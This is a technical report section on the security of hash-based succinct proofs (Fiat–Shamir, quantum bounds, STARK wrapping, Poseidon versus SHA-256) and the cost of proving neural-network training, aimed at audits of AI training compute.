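Nobody can copy an unknown quantum state, so the analyst can't save a quantum prover's state. Recording an answer also means measuring the prover, which can disturb its state so much that it stops working. According to *Post-Quantum Succinct Arguments*, earlier quantum rewinding methods could record only a fixed number of answers, while succinct arguments need a number that grows with the size of the problem. That paper removed this limit for the oldest hash-based argument by repairing the prover's state between runs. *Quantum Rewinding for IOP-Based Succinct Arguments* (2024) extended the approach to the broader family that includes STARKs. Both results concern arguments in which an auditor sends live challenges, so they don't cover the Fiat–Shamir transform.

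### The bound for quantum attackers

For non-interactive proofs, the analyst can avoid rewinding by recording the trainer's hash lookups. A trainer that builds a Merkle tree has to look up the hash of every leaf, so the record contains the whole table. Observing a quantum lookup directly would disturb it, but Mark Zhandry found a way to simulate the hash oracle that keeps the record in superposition too.

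In 2019, Alessandro Chiesa, Peter Manohar and Nicholas Spooner used this method to prove that the general construction behind STARKs is sound in the quantum random oracle model. The underlying protocol must have round-by-round soundness, which means that at every point in an exchange about a false statement, one can tell whether the trainer is "doomed", or almost certain to fail. The round-by-round error ε is the highest probability that a single random challenge takes a trainer out of the doomed state.

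The error of a single round, ε, can be much larger than the error of the whole protocol. Suppose a protocol has 20 rounds, and a cheating trainer needs a lucky challenge in each, which it gets with probability ε = 1/2. Against a live auditor, it succeeds with probability 2⁻²⁰, or about once in a million attempts. With Fiat–Shamir, it can privately redo each round until the hash gives a lucky challenge and then move on to the next, so it needs only about 40 hashes.

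For hashes of λ bits, an attacker who makes t lookups succeeds with a probability of at most about:

- tε + t²/2^λ with an ordinary computer
- t²ε + t³/2^λ with a quantum computer

Both formulas come from the probability that one more lookup gives the attacker what it needs. The new output could be a lucky challenge, with probability ε, or collide with an earlier output, with probability at most t/2^λ. The sum of these two probabilities is p. A classical attacker makes t lookups, so it succeeds with probability at most about tp. A quantum attacker builds up an amplitude, whose square is the probability of success. Each lookup adds at most about √p to the amplitude, so after t lookups the probability is at most about (t√p)² = t²p. With p = 1/10,000 and 10 lookups, the upper bound is about 0.1% for the classical attacker and about 1% for the quantum attacker.

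The table shows the bounds for an attacker who makes 2⁶⁰ lookups of a 256-bit hash, leaving out constant factors:

| Round-by-round error ε | Ordinary attacker | Quantum attacker |
|---|---|---|
| 2⁻¹⁰⁰ | 2⁻⁴⁰ | No guarantee |
| 2⁻¹²⁸ | 2⁻⁶⁸ | 2⁻⁸ |
| 2⁻²⁰⁰ | 2⁻¹³⁶ | 2⁻⁷⁶ |

In the top row, t²ε is 2¹²⁰ × 2⁻¹⁰⁰ = 2²⁰. A probability can't exceed 1, so the bound gives no security guarantee. In the bottom row, t²ε is 2⁻⁸⁰, and the collision term is larger, at 2¹⁸⁰/2²⁵⁶ = 2⁻⁷⁶.

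The 2019 result also covers knowledge soundness, with a bound of the same form. A trainer that uses a quantum computer and gets a proof accepted therefore almost always has the data behind its published hashes.

### Choosing parameters against quantum search

A proof system with an error ε of 2⁻¹²⁸ meets the Ethereum Foundation's target for the end of 2026. But against an attacker who makes 2⁶⁰ quantum lookups, the bound allows a chance of forgery as high as 1 in 256. To have the same margin against quantum search as against classical search, a trainer has to double the exponent of ε.

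Extra queries alone can't protect a STARK from a quantum attacker who searches for a favorable test point. In the worked example, a STARK with a million rows draws its challenges from a field of about 2¹²⁴ elements. A cheating trainer can make a false identity hold at about a million of these elements, so a random test point misses the error with probability about 2⁻¹⁰⁴. A quantum search could find such a point in about 2⁵² tries, regardless of how many queries follow.

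The trainer therefore needs a larger field as well. With about 2²⁴⁸ elements, each folded value takes 32 bytes instead of 16. Reaching 2⁻²⁰⁰ with the proven bound then takes 134 queries instead of 67, and the proof grows from about 315 to 705 kilobytes. Grinding also helps less, because sixteen bits of it multiply a quantum forger's work by only about 2⁸.

A 256-bit hash is probably long enough, because the known algorithm for finding a collision in about 2⁸⁵ steps also needs an enormous quantum memory.

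Even 2⁶⁰ lookups is a very generous allowance for a quantum attacker, because a quantum search has to make its lookups one after another, and each one is a long series of error-corrected operations. At a million lookups per second, 2⁶⁰ would take about 36,000 years. Extra machines help little, because a million quantum computers searching in parallel finish only a thousand times sooner than one. Finding an error that has probability 2⁻¹⁰⁰ takes about 2⁵⁰ lookups, or 36 years on one machine at that speed. The forger also has to search again for each false statement, whereas a recovered trapdoor works for all of them.

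Early quantum computers are therefore unlikely to threaten a STARK with 100 bits of proven security. A trainer whose proof must stay secure for decades may still prefer the larger proof, which adds less than 400 kilobytes.

### What the theorems cover in real systems

Designers used FRI for years before anyone proved that it stays sound after the Fiat–Shamir transform. Block, Garreta and colleagues proved this in *Fiat-Shamir Security of FRI and Related SNARKs* (2023), both for FRI and for batched FRI, which tests many polynomials at once. They also analysed a class of "Plonk-like" protocols that includes Plonky2, a system that combines PLONK's constraints with FRI. They showed that these protocols have round-by-round soundness if a cheating trainer always sends low-degree polynomials, then used FRI to enforce that condition. They concluded in Nethermind's *Fiat-Shamir security of FRI and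 related SNARKs — Part 1* (2023) that the protocols are "as secure as expected".

Round-by-round soundness is also what the 2019 theorem requires, so the two results together give a guarantee against quantum attackers. The strength of that guarantee depends on ε, whose value depends on the proximity gaps that researchers can prove.

A zkVM usually splits a long computation into segments, proves each one, and then proves that it checked the segment proofs. This last step is called recursion, and a long training run would need a lot of it. *How to Prove Post-Quantum Security for Succinct Non-Interactive Reductions* (Chiesa, Di and colleagues, 2025) extends the quantum result to reductions, which are a building block for recursion. A reduction turns a claim into another claim that is easier to check later, without settling either one. The paper proves that hash-based reductions are secure in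 the quantum random oracle model if the underlying protocol has round-by-round security.

Unlike earlier quantum results for these proofs, their result also covers an attacker that chooses its statement after experimenting with the hash. A trainer could do this by trying many slightly different claims about its run and publishing whichever one it managed to forge a proof for.

The theorems do not directly apply to complete zkVMs. The outer proof has to encode the auditor's check of the inner proof, including every hash, as constraints. A random oracle has no code to encode, so developers use the code of a real hash function instead. The soundness of the whole stack then depends on the assumption that the real function behaves enough like a random oracle even when a proof encodes its inner workings.

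### Programs that predict their own challenges

The assumption that a real hash behaves like a random oracle can fail. *How to Prove False Statements* (Khovratovich, Rothblum and Soukhanov, 2025) describes an attack on GKR, a widely studied protocol that proves a computation layer by layer. Cryptographers already knew of protocols that are sound with a random oracle and unsound with any real hash, but they had designed those protocols to fail, whereas developers use GKR in practice.

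The attacker writes a program that computes the Fiat–Shamir hash. The program can then predict the challenge and adjust its values so that a false output passes the check at that one point. This works for any hash function, because the attacker writes the program after the hash is known. An attacker can also take any program and build another that gives the same output on every input, but for which the verifier accepts a proof of a false output.

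Schneier on Security's *New Cryptanalysis of the Fiat-Shamir Protocol* calls the situation "highly contrived" and doesn't expect the result to lead to practical attacks. That seems right when honest developers write the programs, but in an audit of AI training, the party with a reason to cheat may also write the program. Testing wouldn't reveal the problem, since the program's outputs are all correct. The auditor should therefore write the training program itself, or inspect the source code and compile it independently. The auditor can't ban hashes from the program, because a proof of training has to hash the data and weights to link them to the published commitments.

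The attack applies to GKR and not to FRI-based STARKs, but it shows that a proof in the random oracle model can't by itself establish that a real system is sound. *Towards a White-Box Secure Fiat-Shamir Transformation* (Arnon and Yogev, 2025) works toward a version of the transform that would remain secure when the attacker knows the code of the hash.

### Values missing from the hash

Ordinary programming errors have so far caused more trouble than attacks on the hash function itself. OtterSec's *Unfaithful Claims* (2026) reports the same kind of flaw in six proof systems: Jolt, Nexus, Cairo-M, Ceno, Expander and Binius64. Each system failed to include in the Fiat–Shamir hash some value that the verifier used in a later check, and in some cases that value was part of the public statement. A forger with an ordinary computer could solve an equation for the missing value and might then get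 a false compute total accepted in an audit.

Each fix took one or two lines of code. Four teams made theirs within about a week of the report, and the other two took roughly three and four months.

OtterSec attributes the repeated mistake partly to research papers, which usually describe the interactive protocol and leave programmers to work out what to hash. Modern systems also have many layers, and the programmers of each layer may assume that another one hashes a given value. Hashing takes time, which gives programmers a reason to leave values out. Tests with an honest prover rarely catch the error.

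Some libraries now hash every message automatically as the prover sends it. This prevents many mistakes, but Binius64 had a similar design and still failed to hash its public inputs, which the verifier receives separately. Plonky3, a widely used toolkit for building STARKs, had a related flaw. According to Vulners' *EUVD-2026-36119* (2026), an attacker could create different transcripts that produced the same challenges until versions 0.4.3 and 0.5.3 fixed the problem.

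An auditor should keep the exact version of the verifier that accepted a proof, so that it can tell later whether a newly discovered bug affects that proof. The trainer can make a new proof with the corrected software if it has saved its data and intermediate weights.

### Poseidon and SHA-256

All of these results assume a good hash function, and many STARKs use a recent one. SHA-256 works on individual bits, which are inefficient to express over a large prime field, so proving that one 64-byte block was hashed correctly can take tens of thousands of constraints. Poseidon, published in 2019, works directly on field elements and needs only hundreds. The difference matters most in recursion, where each proof has to verify the hashes in the previous one.

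Poseidon's simple algebra also helps attackers. The function repeats a round that raises values to a small power and mixes them, so an attacker can write the whole function as polynomial equations and try to solve them. Each round multiplies the degree of the equations, so the defence is to use enough rounds, but it is hard to estimate how many are enough.

The Ethereum Foundation started a research programme in November 2024 to test Poseidon's security, with bounties for attacks on weakened versions. *Skipping Class* (Merz and Rodríguez García, 2026) presents improved attacks on Poseidon2, a faster successor with a simpler mixing step. According to *Poseidon Cryptanalysis Initiative 2024–2026* (Khovratovich, 2026), the attacks can skip about t/4 full rounds, where t is the number of values in the function's state. They don't break the recommended parameters, but they reduce the safety margin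 enough that the programme returned to the original Poseidon.

In April 2026, someone claimed a $32,000 prize for two inputs to full-strength Poseidon that agree in three output values. Such a partial collision is much easier to find than a full one. Three 31-bit values contain 93 bits, so an ordinary collision search would need only about 2⁴⁷ tries even for a perfect hash, while a full collision requires seven matching values, or about 2¹⁰⁹ tries. Seven values also make λ only about 217, which raises the collision term against 2⁶⁰ quantum lookups from 2⁻⁷⁶ to 2⁻³⁷. Khovratovich describes Poseidon's quantum security, and its security inside the Fiat–Shamir transform, as "largely unexplored".

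In August 2026, Justin Drake, a researcher at the Ethereum Foundation, announced that the Foundation was dropping Poseidon from its plans for Ethereum's base layer in favor of a conventional hash, either SHA or BLAKE. *The Ethereum Foundation Spent Eight Years on a Hash* (Ivezic, 2026) reports that nobody had published a practical break of Poseidon at its recommended strength. The Foundation switched because new proof systems, which work over binary fields, handle conventional hashes much faster. One prototype, Flock, proves 42,100 SHA-256 blocks per second on a single laptop core. At that speed, proving the hash of a billion 16-bit weights would take about 12 minutes. Flock's developers don't yet recommend it for production.

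SHA-256 has had about 25 years of public analysis, and AI may make that history more valuable. In November 2026, the AI company MiniMax reported that its internal model had found practical collisions in Waterfall-256 and Blender-256, two old candidates in the competition that produced SHA-3. Neither design had a known practical collision attack before, mainly because few people had tried to find one. Finding a collision in either now takes under three seconds on one processor core. Poseidon has been studied far more, and Ivezic reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview improved the known attacks on it by less than a factor of ten.

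A trainer would be wise to use SHA-256 for the commitments it publishes before or during a run. If a hash breaks, the trainer can redo a proof with a different hash, but it can't make an earlier commitment binding again. Poseidon is a more acceptable risk inside the recursion, where the trainer can replace it.

Events in December 2026 strengthened the case for hashes over elliptic curves. Anthropic and OpenAI said that unreleased AI models had found weaknesses in some cryptography already in use, but withheld the details. The Ethereum Foundation then warned that BN254 is insecure, and *Ethereum Foundation says widely used cryptography is weak* (Abrams, 2026) reports that the danger comes from today's computers as well as quantum ones. The older estimate of about 100 bits of security for BN254 is therefore no longer reliable. *Buterin* (Halvorsen, 2026) reports that Ethereum co-founder Vitalik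 Buterin no longer considers BLS12-381 comfortably safe either, though he cited unverified rumours. He also said that Ethereum had reworked its plans towards hash-based cryptography.

The companies said that the findings don't affect the US government's post-quantum standards. This is reassuring because one of these standards, the signature scheme SLH-DSA, uses SHA-2 (the family that includes SHA-256) or SHA-3. But SLH-DSA's designers avoided relying on collision resistance, which the Merkle trees in a STARK depend on. The statement therefore doesn't completely rule out a weakness in SHA-256 that would matter for proofs about training.

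## Wrapping a hash-based proof in a pairing-based one

STARK-based systems often wrap their proofs. The prover makes a STARK, then makes a pairing-based proof that the STARK passed the verifier's checks, and publishes only the second proof. Wrapping shrinks the proof from hundreds of kilobytes to a few hundred bytes, but it makes the system rely on elliptic curves, which STARKs avoid.

### From many STARKs to one small proof

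RISC Zero's *Recursive Proving* sets out the steps for its zkVM:

1. The prover runs the program and cuts the run into segments.
2. It makes a STARK for each segment.
3. It "lifts" each STARK by making a new STARK, which proves that the old one verifies. The lifted proofs all have the same format, however long their segments were.
4. It joins the lifted proofs in pairs. Each join gives one STARK, which proves that both earlier ones verify. With 1,000 segments, 999 joins in ten rounds leave a single STARK of about 200 kilobytes.
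5. It repeats the last step with a different hash function, which suits the 254-bit numbers of the BN254 curve. Encoding the usual hash in the final proof would take many more constraints.
6. It makes a Groth16 proof that it knows a STARK that the verifier accepts.

SP1 works in much the same way, but offers PLONK as well as Groth16 for the last step.

Wrapping also removes much of the inconvenience of Groth16, whose setup ceremony covers only one computation. With wrapping, that computation is always checking a STARK, so one ceremony serves every program. A trainer could revise its training code every week without a new ceremony. SP1's Groth16 ceremony had 18 contributors, whom Succinct lists by name. Users who don't trust them can choose PLONK, which relies on an older shared ceremony.

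The table combines sizes from Succinct's *Proof Types* with July 2025 benchmarks from Starknet's *Overview of zkVM and Proof Systems* (2025). Gas is the unit in which Ethereum charges for computation and data.

| Proof | Size | Cost of checking |
|---|---|---|
| RISC Zero, single STARK | 223 kilobytes | 10–24 milliseconds |
| SP1, single STARK | 1,316 kilobytes | About 100 milliseconds |
| SP1, wrapped in PLONK | About 868 bytes | About 300,000 gas |
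| SP1, wrapped in Groth16 | About 260 bytes | About 270,000 gas |

SP1's Groth16 proof is about twice the 128 bytes given earlier because it stores the curve points uncompressed. The sizes of the single STARKs hardly depend on the length of the run. For example, RISC Zero's proof was the same size for 166,000 processor cycles as for 21 million.

The computation needed for wrapping doesn't grow with the training run either, and it is negligible compared with proving the run. According to Succinct, a PLONK wrapper adds about a minute and a half to the proving time, and PLONK takes three to four times as long as Groth16. A Groth16 wrapper would therefore take 20 to 30 seconds. Succinct's *Hardware Requirements* recommends at least 16 processor cores and 16 gigabytes of memory, which any trainer has.

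### Why the weaker layer sets the security

A wrapped proof about training is a claim only that the trainer knows a STARK that the verifier accepts for this program and this result. A forger can either forge a STARK and wrap it honestly or forge the wrapper. The chance of a successful forgery is therefore at most the sum of the chances of forging each layer, and the weakest layer contributes the most to that sum.

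RISC Zero's security table gives its layers similar ratings against ordinary computers, with 96 bits for segment proofs, 99 for recursion and 99 or more for the wrapper. It lists the two STARK layers, segment proofs and recursion, as quantum safe and the wrapper as not quantum safe.

A quantum attacker who has recovered the trapdoor can forge a Groth16 proof of any statement, and so can produce a wrapper for a STARK proof that doesn't exist. Adding queries or using longer hashes in the STARK layers doesn't prevent this, because the forgery doesn't involve those layers.

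SP1 and RISC Zero both wrap their proofs on BN254, the curve that the Ethereum Foundation called insecure in December 2026. RISC Zero's rating of 99 bits for its wrapper is therefore probably too high, even against attackers without quantum computers.

The forger still can't produce the missing STARK. An auditor can ignore the wrapper by obtaining the STARK, checking it directly and confirming that it refers to the right program and result. ProveKit is another proof system with a Groth16 wrapper, and its *Security and trust model* gives the same advice to users who worry about quantum attacks. The document recommends the wrapper for cheap checking on a blockchain, not as a long-term guarantee.

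How much security this restores depends on the inner proof. RISC Zero's STARKs rely only on hashing, but their 96 bits of security assume that no attack on STARKs is better than the best known one. Researchers began to refute conjectures of this kind in 2025. The current version of SP1 uses a proven bound instead, but Succinct states that SP1's memory check assumes that discrete logarithms are hard on another elliptic curve.

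SP1 must check that each value a program reads from memory is the value it last wrote there, even when the read and the write fall in different pieces of the run. It turns every read and write into a curve point and compares the totals. A trainer that can compute discrete logarithms with a quantum computer might find false reads that give the same total. It could then, for example, write one set of weights to memory and read back another. SP1's inner proof may therefore not be enough for an auditor who wants a proof that a quantum computer can't forge.

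Checking the inner proof also relies on software that fewer people may have tested. EconoTimes' *SP1 6.8.1 Closes a Rust Verifier Flaw That Could Pass Invalid Proofs* (2026) reports a bug that affected users who checked SP1's STARKs directly with the standard verifier. A malicious prover could misstate the dimensions of its data and might get a false proof accepted. An auditor that has kept the STARK can recheck it with the corrected verifier in a fraction of a second.

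### Google's proof about breaking elliptic curves

In March 2026, Babbush and colleagues, most of them at Google Quantum AI, published a much lower estimate of how large a quantum computer must be to break 256-bit elliptic curves. They withheld the quantum circuits behind the estimate because an attacker could use them, and instead published a wrapped SP1 proof for each of two circuits.

Each proof supports a claim much like a compute claim about training. The claim is that the team has a circuit with a certain SHA-256 hash, that the circuit stays within stated limits on qubits and operations, and that it correctly added points on the curve for 9,024 test inputs. Point addition makes up nearly all the work of the full attack, which performs it 28 times. The program derived the test inputs from the circuit, so the team couldn't pick favorable inputs. A circuit that failed on more than 1% of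 inputs would pass all 9,024 tests with probability at most 0.99⁹⁰²⁴, or about 2⁻¹³⁰.

Simulating the tests took billions of processor cycles, which SP1 proved in pieces of about 4 million instructions. SP1's STARKs are not zero-knowledge, so the team wrapped the resulting proof in Groth16 for secrecy.

Babbush and colleagues call it a "practical irony" that the attack their paper describes could forge the paper's own proof. They point out that the proof is still sound because no sufficiently large quantum computer exists yet. This is a fair defence for a claim that had to convince readers in 2026, but it would be weaker for a claim about a training run that a court might examine in 2045.

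### A false proof from a faulty program

Within three weeks, Trail of Bits had produced a false proof without a quantum computer. *We beat Google’s zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* presents a proof of a circuit that seems better than Google's on every measure. Google's verification software accepted the proof, according to which the circuit uses no quantum gates of the most resource-intensive type. The circuit actually uses about 6 million of them and breaks a rule that every quantum circuit must obey.

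The errors were in the program that Google had asked SP1 to prove; SP1 and Groth16 worked correctly. The program read the secret circuit without checking that the file was well formed, which allowed some operations to go uncounted, and it never tested whether the circuit obeyed that rule. Trail of Bits suspects that the developers left out safety checks to save time, because a zkVM has to prove every check along with the rest of the program. Developers of a training program would face the same pressure, since it repeats its operations far more often.

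Google patched the program and issued new proofs for the same circuits, so its scientific claims still hold. The new proofs have a different verification key, which is a fingerprint of the program that the verifier checks the proof against. The false proof had the same key as Google's original proofs, and nothing in it revealed that it was false, so verifiers have to stop accepting the old key after a fix like this.

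A proof system certifies that a particular program ran and gave a particular result, but not that the program measures the right thing. Succinct says this in its documentation, and tells developers to treat everything the prover supplies as untrusted and to check it inside the program. Suppose a program calculates the FLOP of a training run from layer sizes in a private settings file. If it never compares those sizes with the actual weights, a trainer can enter smaller sizes and get a valid proof of a false total.

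Shared code can contain the same kind of mistake. *AI meets Cryptography 2* (Chaliasos and Pham, 2026) reports that an AI auditing tool found a library for the zkVM OpenVM that accepted a value from the prover without a necessary check. Programs that used the library could certify false results, even though OpenVM's proof system was sound. The developers have since fixed the library.

Succinct recommends that high-stakes applications accept proofs only from approved provers, who separately confirm that the result is correct. That precaution doesn't suit a training audit, where the prover is the party under suspicion. The auditor instead has to inspect the source code and compile it, which also guards against programs that predict their own challenges. RISC Zero provides a tool that always compiles the same source to the same program, so the auditor can compare the program it compiled with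 the one named in the proof.

### Whether an auditor needs a small proof

Developers wrap proofs mainly because blockchains charge for every byte of a proof and every step of checking it. Ethereum charges at least 16 gas for each non-zero byte in a transaction, so posting RISC Zero's 223-kilobyte STARK would cost about 3.6 million gas, even before checking it. That is 13 times the total cost of checking an SP1 proof wrapped in Groth16.

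An auditor does not pay these costs. Storing a 223-kilobyte proof for 50 years costs about a quarter of a cent at 2 cents per gigabyte per month, and checking it takes less time than opening the file by hand. SP1's STARK is larger, but still no bigger than a phone photo.

This changes little when there are many verifiers. Sending the 223-kilobyte proof to a million people would take 223 gigabytes of data transfer, which costs about $20 at 9 cents per gigabyte. A trainer that wants a public record on a blockchain can post a 32-byte hash of the STARK and store the STARK itself elsewhere. The record then shows that the STARK existed when the hash was posted, but not that it is valid.

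Small proofs are most useful on devices with very little memory or bandwidth. The largest standard QR code holds 2,953 bytes, enough for either of SP1's wrapped proofs but not for a STARK. Succinct's *sp1-verifier 6.4.0* lets developers leave out the STARK verifier when they build for constrained devices. A security chip might check a proof about a model's training before allowing the model to run, but the computer around it has to load gigabytes of weights, so another 200 kilobytes would hardly matter. Small devices are also often hard to update, and one that could check only Groth16 proofs would keep accepting forgeries after a quantum computer had recovered the trapdoor.

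Privacy is a better reason for a trainer to wrap, as it was for Google. The trainer could publish the wrapper and give the STARK to the auditor in confidence. The merged STARK proves facts about earlier proofs rather than directly about the weights, so it probably leaks less than those proofs would, but the auditor would still have to keep it secret.

A hash-based last layer would avoid this compromise. The trainer would make one more STARK, with masks and salts, to prove that it knows the merged STARK. The resulting proof would be zero-knowledge, use no elliptic curves, and be checkable by anyone. It would be a few hundred kilobytes instead of a few hundred bytes, but the benefits justify the larger size for an audit.

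### Systems without the wrapper in late 2026

Ethereum created much of the demand for wrapping, but the Ethereum Foundation's targets now exclude wrappers that need a trusted setup. The blockchain Starknet already relies on hash-based proofs. In its benchmarks, proofs from its newer prover, Stwo, were roughly 0.8 to 1.2 megabytes.

Other developers are adding post-quantum options. *Magnetar brings faster, simpler, quantum-ready zero-knowledge proofs* (Potts, 2026) describes a Microsoft Research system that proves programs written in standard programming languages and is designed to resist quantum attacks. On 29 November 2026, LayerZero, a blockchain software company, announced a hash-based version of its prover Jolt Pro. According to *LayerZero Adds Hash-Based Proving to Jolt Pro* (Chowdhary, 2026), this version will give the company's Zero blockchain a second post-quantum option, alongside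 the lattice-based Akita.

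## What it costs to prove neural network training

Leaving out the wrapper makes a proof larger but hardly changes proving time, because proving the computation itself takes nearly all of that time. For neural networks, proving a computation takes from about 40 to thousands of times as long as running it. Using hashes instead of elliptic curves reduces proving time, but the methods for proving matrix multiplication and rounding affect it at least as much.

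### Curve arithmetic and hashing

In a pairing-based SNARK, the trainer commits to its data by multiplying each value by a fixed curve point and adding the results, an operation called multi-scalar multiplication. In a STARK, it uses a fast Fourier transform to extend the values into a longer table, then hashes the table.

Counting machine operations gives a rough comparison. A number in a 256-bit field fills eight 32-bit words. Multiplying two such numbers takes 64 word multiplications, and reducing the result modulo the prime takes about 72 more, for a total of about 136. Many STARKs use fields whose elements fit in one word, such as Baby Bear (the numbers modulo 2³¹ − 2²⁷ + 1) or Mersenne-31 (modulo 2³¹ − 1). Multiplying and reducing in these fields takes about 3 word multiplications, so the 256-bit field needs about 45 times as many.

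How much more computation a pairing-based commitment takes than a hash-based one depends on the size of the values. Adding two curve points takes about 12 multiplications in the large field, or 1,600 word multiplications. The usual method cuts each value into 16-bit pieces and does about one addition per piece, so a 16-bit weight takes 1,600 word multiplications and a full 256-bit value takes 26,000. In a STARK with a blowup factor of 2 and a table of 2²⁴ entries, the transforms take about 110 word multiplications per value, and a fast conventional hash adds about 100 simpler operations. By this count, a pairing-based commitment takes about 8 times as much computation as a hash-based one for 16-bit weights and over 100 times as much for 256-bit values. A blowup factor of 8 would cut these ratios by almost three quarters.

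Measured differences can be larger. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes a hash-based prover that extends 218 million values in 6.2 milliseconds on one graphics processor (GPU), or about 0.03 seconds per billion values, not counting hashing. *zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a curve-based system, now called VeriLoRA, for proving fine-tuning steps. Its commitments took 156 seconds for a model with 3 billion weights, or about 52 seconds per billion weights. Part of this gap comes from Sable's newer chip and more optimised software, and part from the intermediate values that VeriLoRA's figure also covers.

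### What the ratio leaves out

A random challenge from a 31-bit field would give a cheating trainer about a one in two billion chance of passing on each attempt, which is far too high. Small-field systems therefore draw their challenges from an extension field, where each element consists of several small numbers. Sable uses extensions of degree 4 and 8. A multiplication takes about 24 word multiplications in degree 4 and about 72 in degree 8, so the speed advantage over a 256-bit field shrinks from 45 times to about 6 times and 2 times, respectively. A wide margin against quantum search requires the larger extension, which has about 2²⁴⁸ elements, and this removes much of the speed gained from small fields. Sable limits the loss by using ordinary 31-bit arithmetic wherever it can, including in the first round of many steps.

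Memory speed also matters. In *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) measured the main operations on an Nvidia A100. The time to multiply long lists of numbers depended mostly on moving them to and from memory, in both a 31-bit and a 254-bit field. The 31-bit field is then close to 8 times as fast, because it moves one-eighth as many bytes.

Small fields also require extra checks. A sum of 32,768 products of 8-bit integers can reach about 2²⁹, close to the limit of 2³¹. If a sum passes the limit, it wraps around, and a false result can satisfy the equation. Sable therefore has to prove that every intermediate value stays within bounds. In a 256-bit field, the numbers in a neural network are far too small to wrap around.

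Binary fields make conventional hashes faster to prove, but training consists mostly of multiplying ordinary numbers, which takes extra constraints in a binary field. Binary fields might therefore help a trainer more with proving the hash of its weights than with proving its training steps.

### The same network with both kinds of commitment

Xia and colleagues also proved one block of a transformer, the type of network behind language models, with the same prover and different commitments:

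| | Elliptic-curve commitments (Hyrax or KZG) | Hash-based commitment (Orion) |
|---|---|---|
| Field | 254-bit | Mersenne-31 |
| Proving time | 13.5–14.2 seconds | 9.3 seconds |
| Proof size | 0.90–0.96 megabytes | 6.56 megabytes |
| Checking time | 5.8–6.1 seconds | 2.4 seconds |

In this test, the hash-based version, which is quantum-resistant, was about a third faster to prove, but its proof was about seven times as large. Making and opening commitments took less than a second in every version, at most 5.5% of the proving time, so most of the speedup must have come from the smaller field.

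Commitments take a larger share of the time in other systems. In ZKTorch, which uses KZG, making commitments took 56% of the time. In VeriLoRA, opening them took 47% of the time for a 7-billion-weight model with inputs of 64 tokens, but 26% with 2,048 tokens. Opening the fixed weights took about 11.5 seconds in both cases, while the work for intermediate values grew with the input.

### Checking a matrix product

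Multiplying two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices takes 69 billion multiplications. If each became a constraint, proving even a small training run would be impractical. Freivalds' check, from the 1970s, avoids the need for a constraint per multiplication by testing the product on one random vector.

Suppose A has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B has rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The trainer claims that their product C has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). Take the random vector r = (3, 10):

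- B·r = (75, 101)
- A·(75, 101) = (277, 629)
- C·r = (277, 629)

The results match. If the trainer had claimed 51 instead of 50, the last line would end in 639. The error would go unnoticed only if the second entry of r happened to be 0.

The check needs three matrix-vector multiplications, which take about 50 million ordinary multiplications for 4,096 × 4,096 matrices. The auditor isn't allowed to see the matrices, so the trainer has to include these multiplications in the proof. As with any random check, the trainer must also commit to the matrices A, B and C before anyone chooses the random vector r.

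### Sumcheck

The sumcheck protocol reduces the auditor's work further, to one value from each matrix. Peng and colleagues note that many proof systems for neural networks use it because it suits computations arranged in layers. For the same matrices, it works as follows:

1. The auditor picks two random numbers, say u = 2 and v = 3. Combining the rows of A with weights 1 − u and u gives −(1, 2) + 2·(3, 4) = (5, 6). Combining the columns of B with weights 1 − v and v gives (8, 10). Combining both the rows and the columns of C gives 100.
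2. If C is the correct product, then 5·8 + 6·10 must equal 100.
3. The trainer replaces each pair of numbers with a line. The line 5 + X equals 5 at X = 0 and 6 at X = 1, and 8 + 2X does the same for 8 and 10. The trainer sends their product, g(X) = 40 + 18X + 2X². The auditor checks that g(0) + g(1) = 40 + 60 = 100.
4. The auditor picks a random X, say 4, and calculates g(4) = 144. The trainer opens its commitments to A and B to show that the two lines have the values 9 and 16 there. Their product is 144, so the auditor accepts.

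If 51 replaced 50, the value in step 1 would be 106. The trainer would then have to send a false polynomial with g(0) + g(1) = 106, which can agree with the true one at no more than two values of X.

For larger matrices, the trainer repeats the last two steps, halving the lists each time. Multiplying two 4,096 by 4,096 matrices takes 12 rounds, each with a three-number message. The trainer's extra work grows with the number of entries (about 17 million per matrix) rather than the number of multiplications (69 billion).

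Training needs about three matrix products per layer, one in the forward pass and two in the backward pass, and sumcheck can prove all of them. It can also prove many products together. *zkDL* (Sun, Bai and colleagues, 2023) did this by stacking matrices from different layers and training steps, which cut the proving time for a network with 10 million weights from 49 seconds per step to less than one second.

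Sumcheck uses the commitments only to supply the values at the end. A designer can therefore combine it with curves or with Merkle trees.

### Lookup tables for nonlinear functions

Between the matrix products, a network applies functions such as exponentials and square roots, which are awkward to express as additions and multiplications. The trainer instead publishes a table of all valid input-output pairs and proves that every pair it used is in the table.

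Suppose the table contains 1, 2 and 3, and the trainer used the values 1, 3 and 3. It states how often it used each entry, here once, never and twice. The auditor picks a random β, and both sides add up fractions:

1/(β + 1) + 1/(β + 3) + 1/(β + 3) = 1·1/(β + 1) + 0·1/(β + 2) + 2·1/(β + 3)

A value missing from the table, such as 5, would add the fraction 1/(β + 5) to the left side, and no choice of counts could balance it except at a few values of β.

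A single table would be impractical for a function with very large inputs, so Liao and colleagues split the input of an exponential into five parts and look up each part in a table of 65,536 entries. They then multiply the five results to get the answer, because the exponential of a sum is the product of the exponentials.

Lookups affect the two families differently. In VeriLoRA, the trainer has to commit to the fractions in the lookup argument. These fractions are full-size field elements even when the original values are small, so committing to them takes about 16 times as many curve additions as committing to 16-bit weights. Newer systems, including Sable, prove the sum of these fractions layer by layer without committing to them.

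Small fields cause another problem here, because their arithmetic is modulo p. A trainer that used the same invalid value exactly p times would add p equal fractions, which sum to zero. This is a realistic concern, since Sable's proof for 16,384 tokens contains about 7 × 10¹¹ lookups, over 300 times p. Solberg avoids this problem by splitting the lookups into groups smaller than p.

### What existing systems achieve

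The table draws on Sun and colleagues, Liao and colleagues, Xia and colleagues, and Solberg, who also describes Anthropic's FlashProve.

| System | Computation proved | Commitment | Quantum-resistant soundness | Proving time | Size | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkDL | Full training steps, 10 million weights, 64 examples per step | Hyrax | No | 0.86 seconds per step | 9 kilobytes per step | One A100 |
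| zkLLM | Forward pass, 13 billion weights, 2,048 tokens | Hyrax-style | No | 803 seconds | Under 200 kilobytes | One A100 |
| VeriLoRA | One fine-tuning step, 13 billion weights, one example | Hyrax | No | 249 seconds, plus 554 for commitments | 233 megabytes of commitments | One A100 |
| Sable | Forward pass, 32 billion weights, 4,096 tokens | Merkle trees | Yes, with large enough margins | 92.5 seconds | 141 megabytes | One RTX PRO 6000 |
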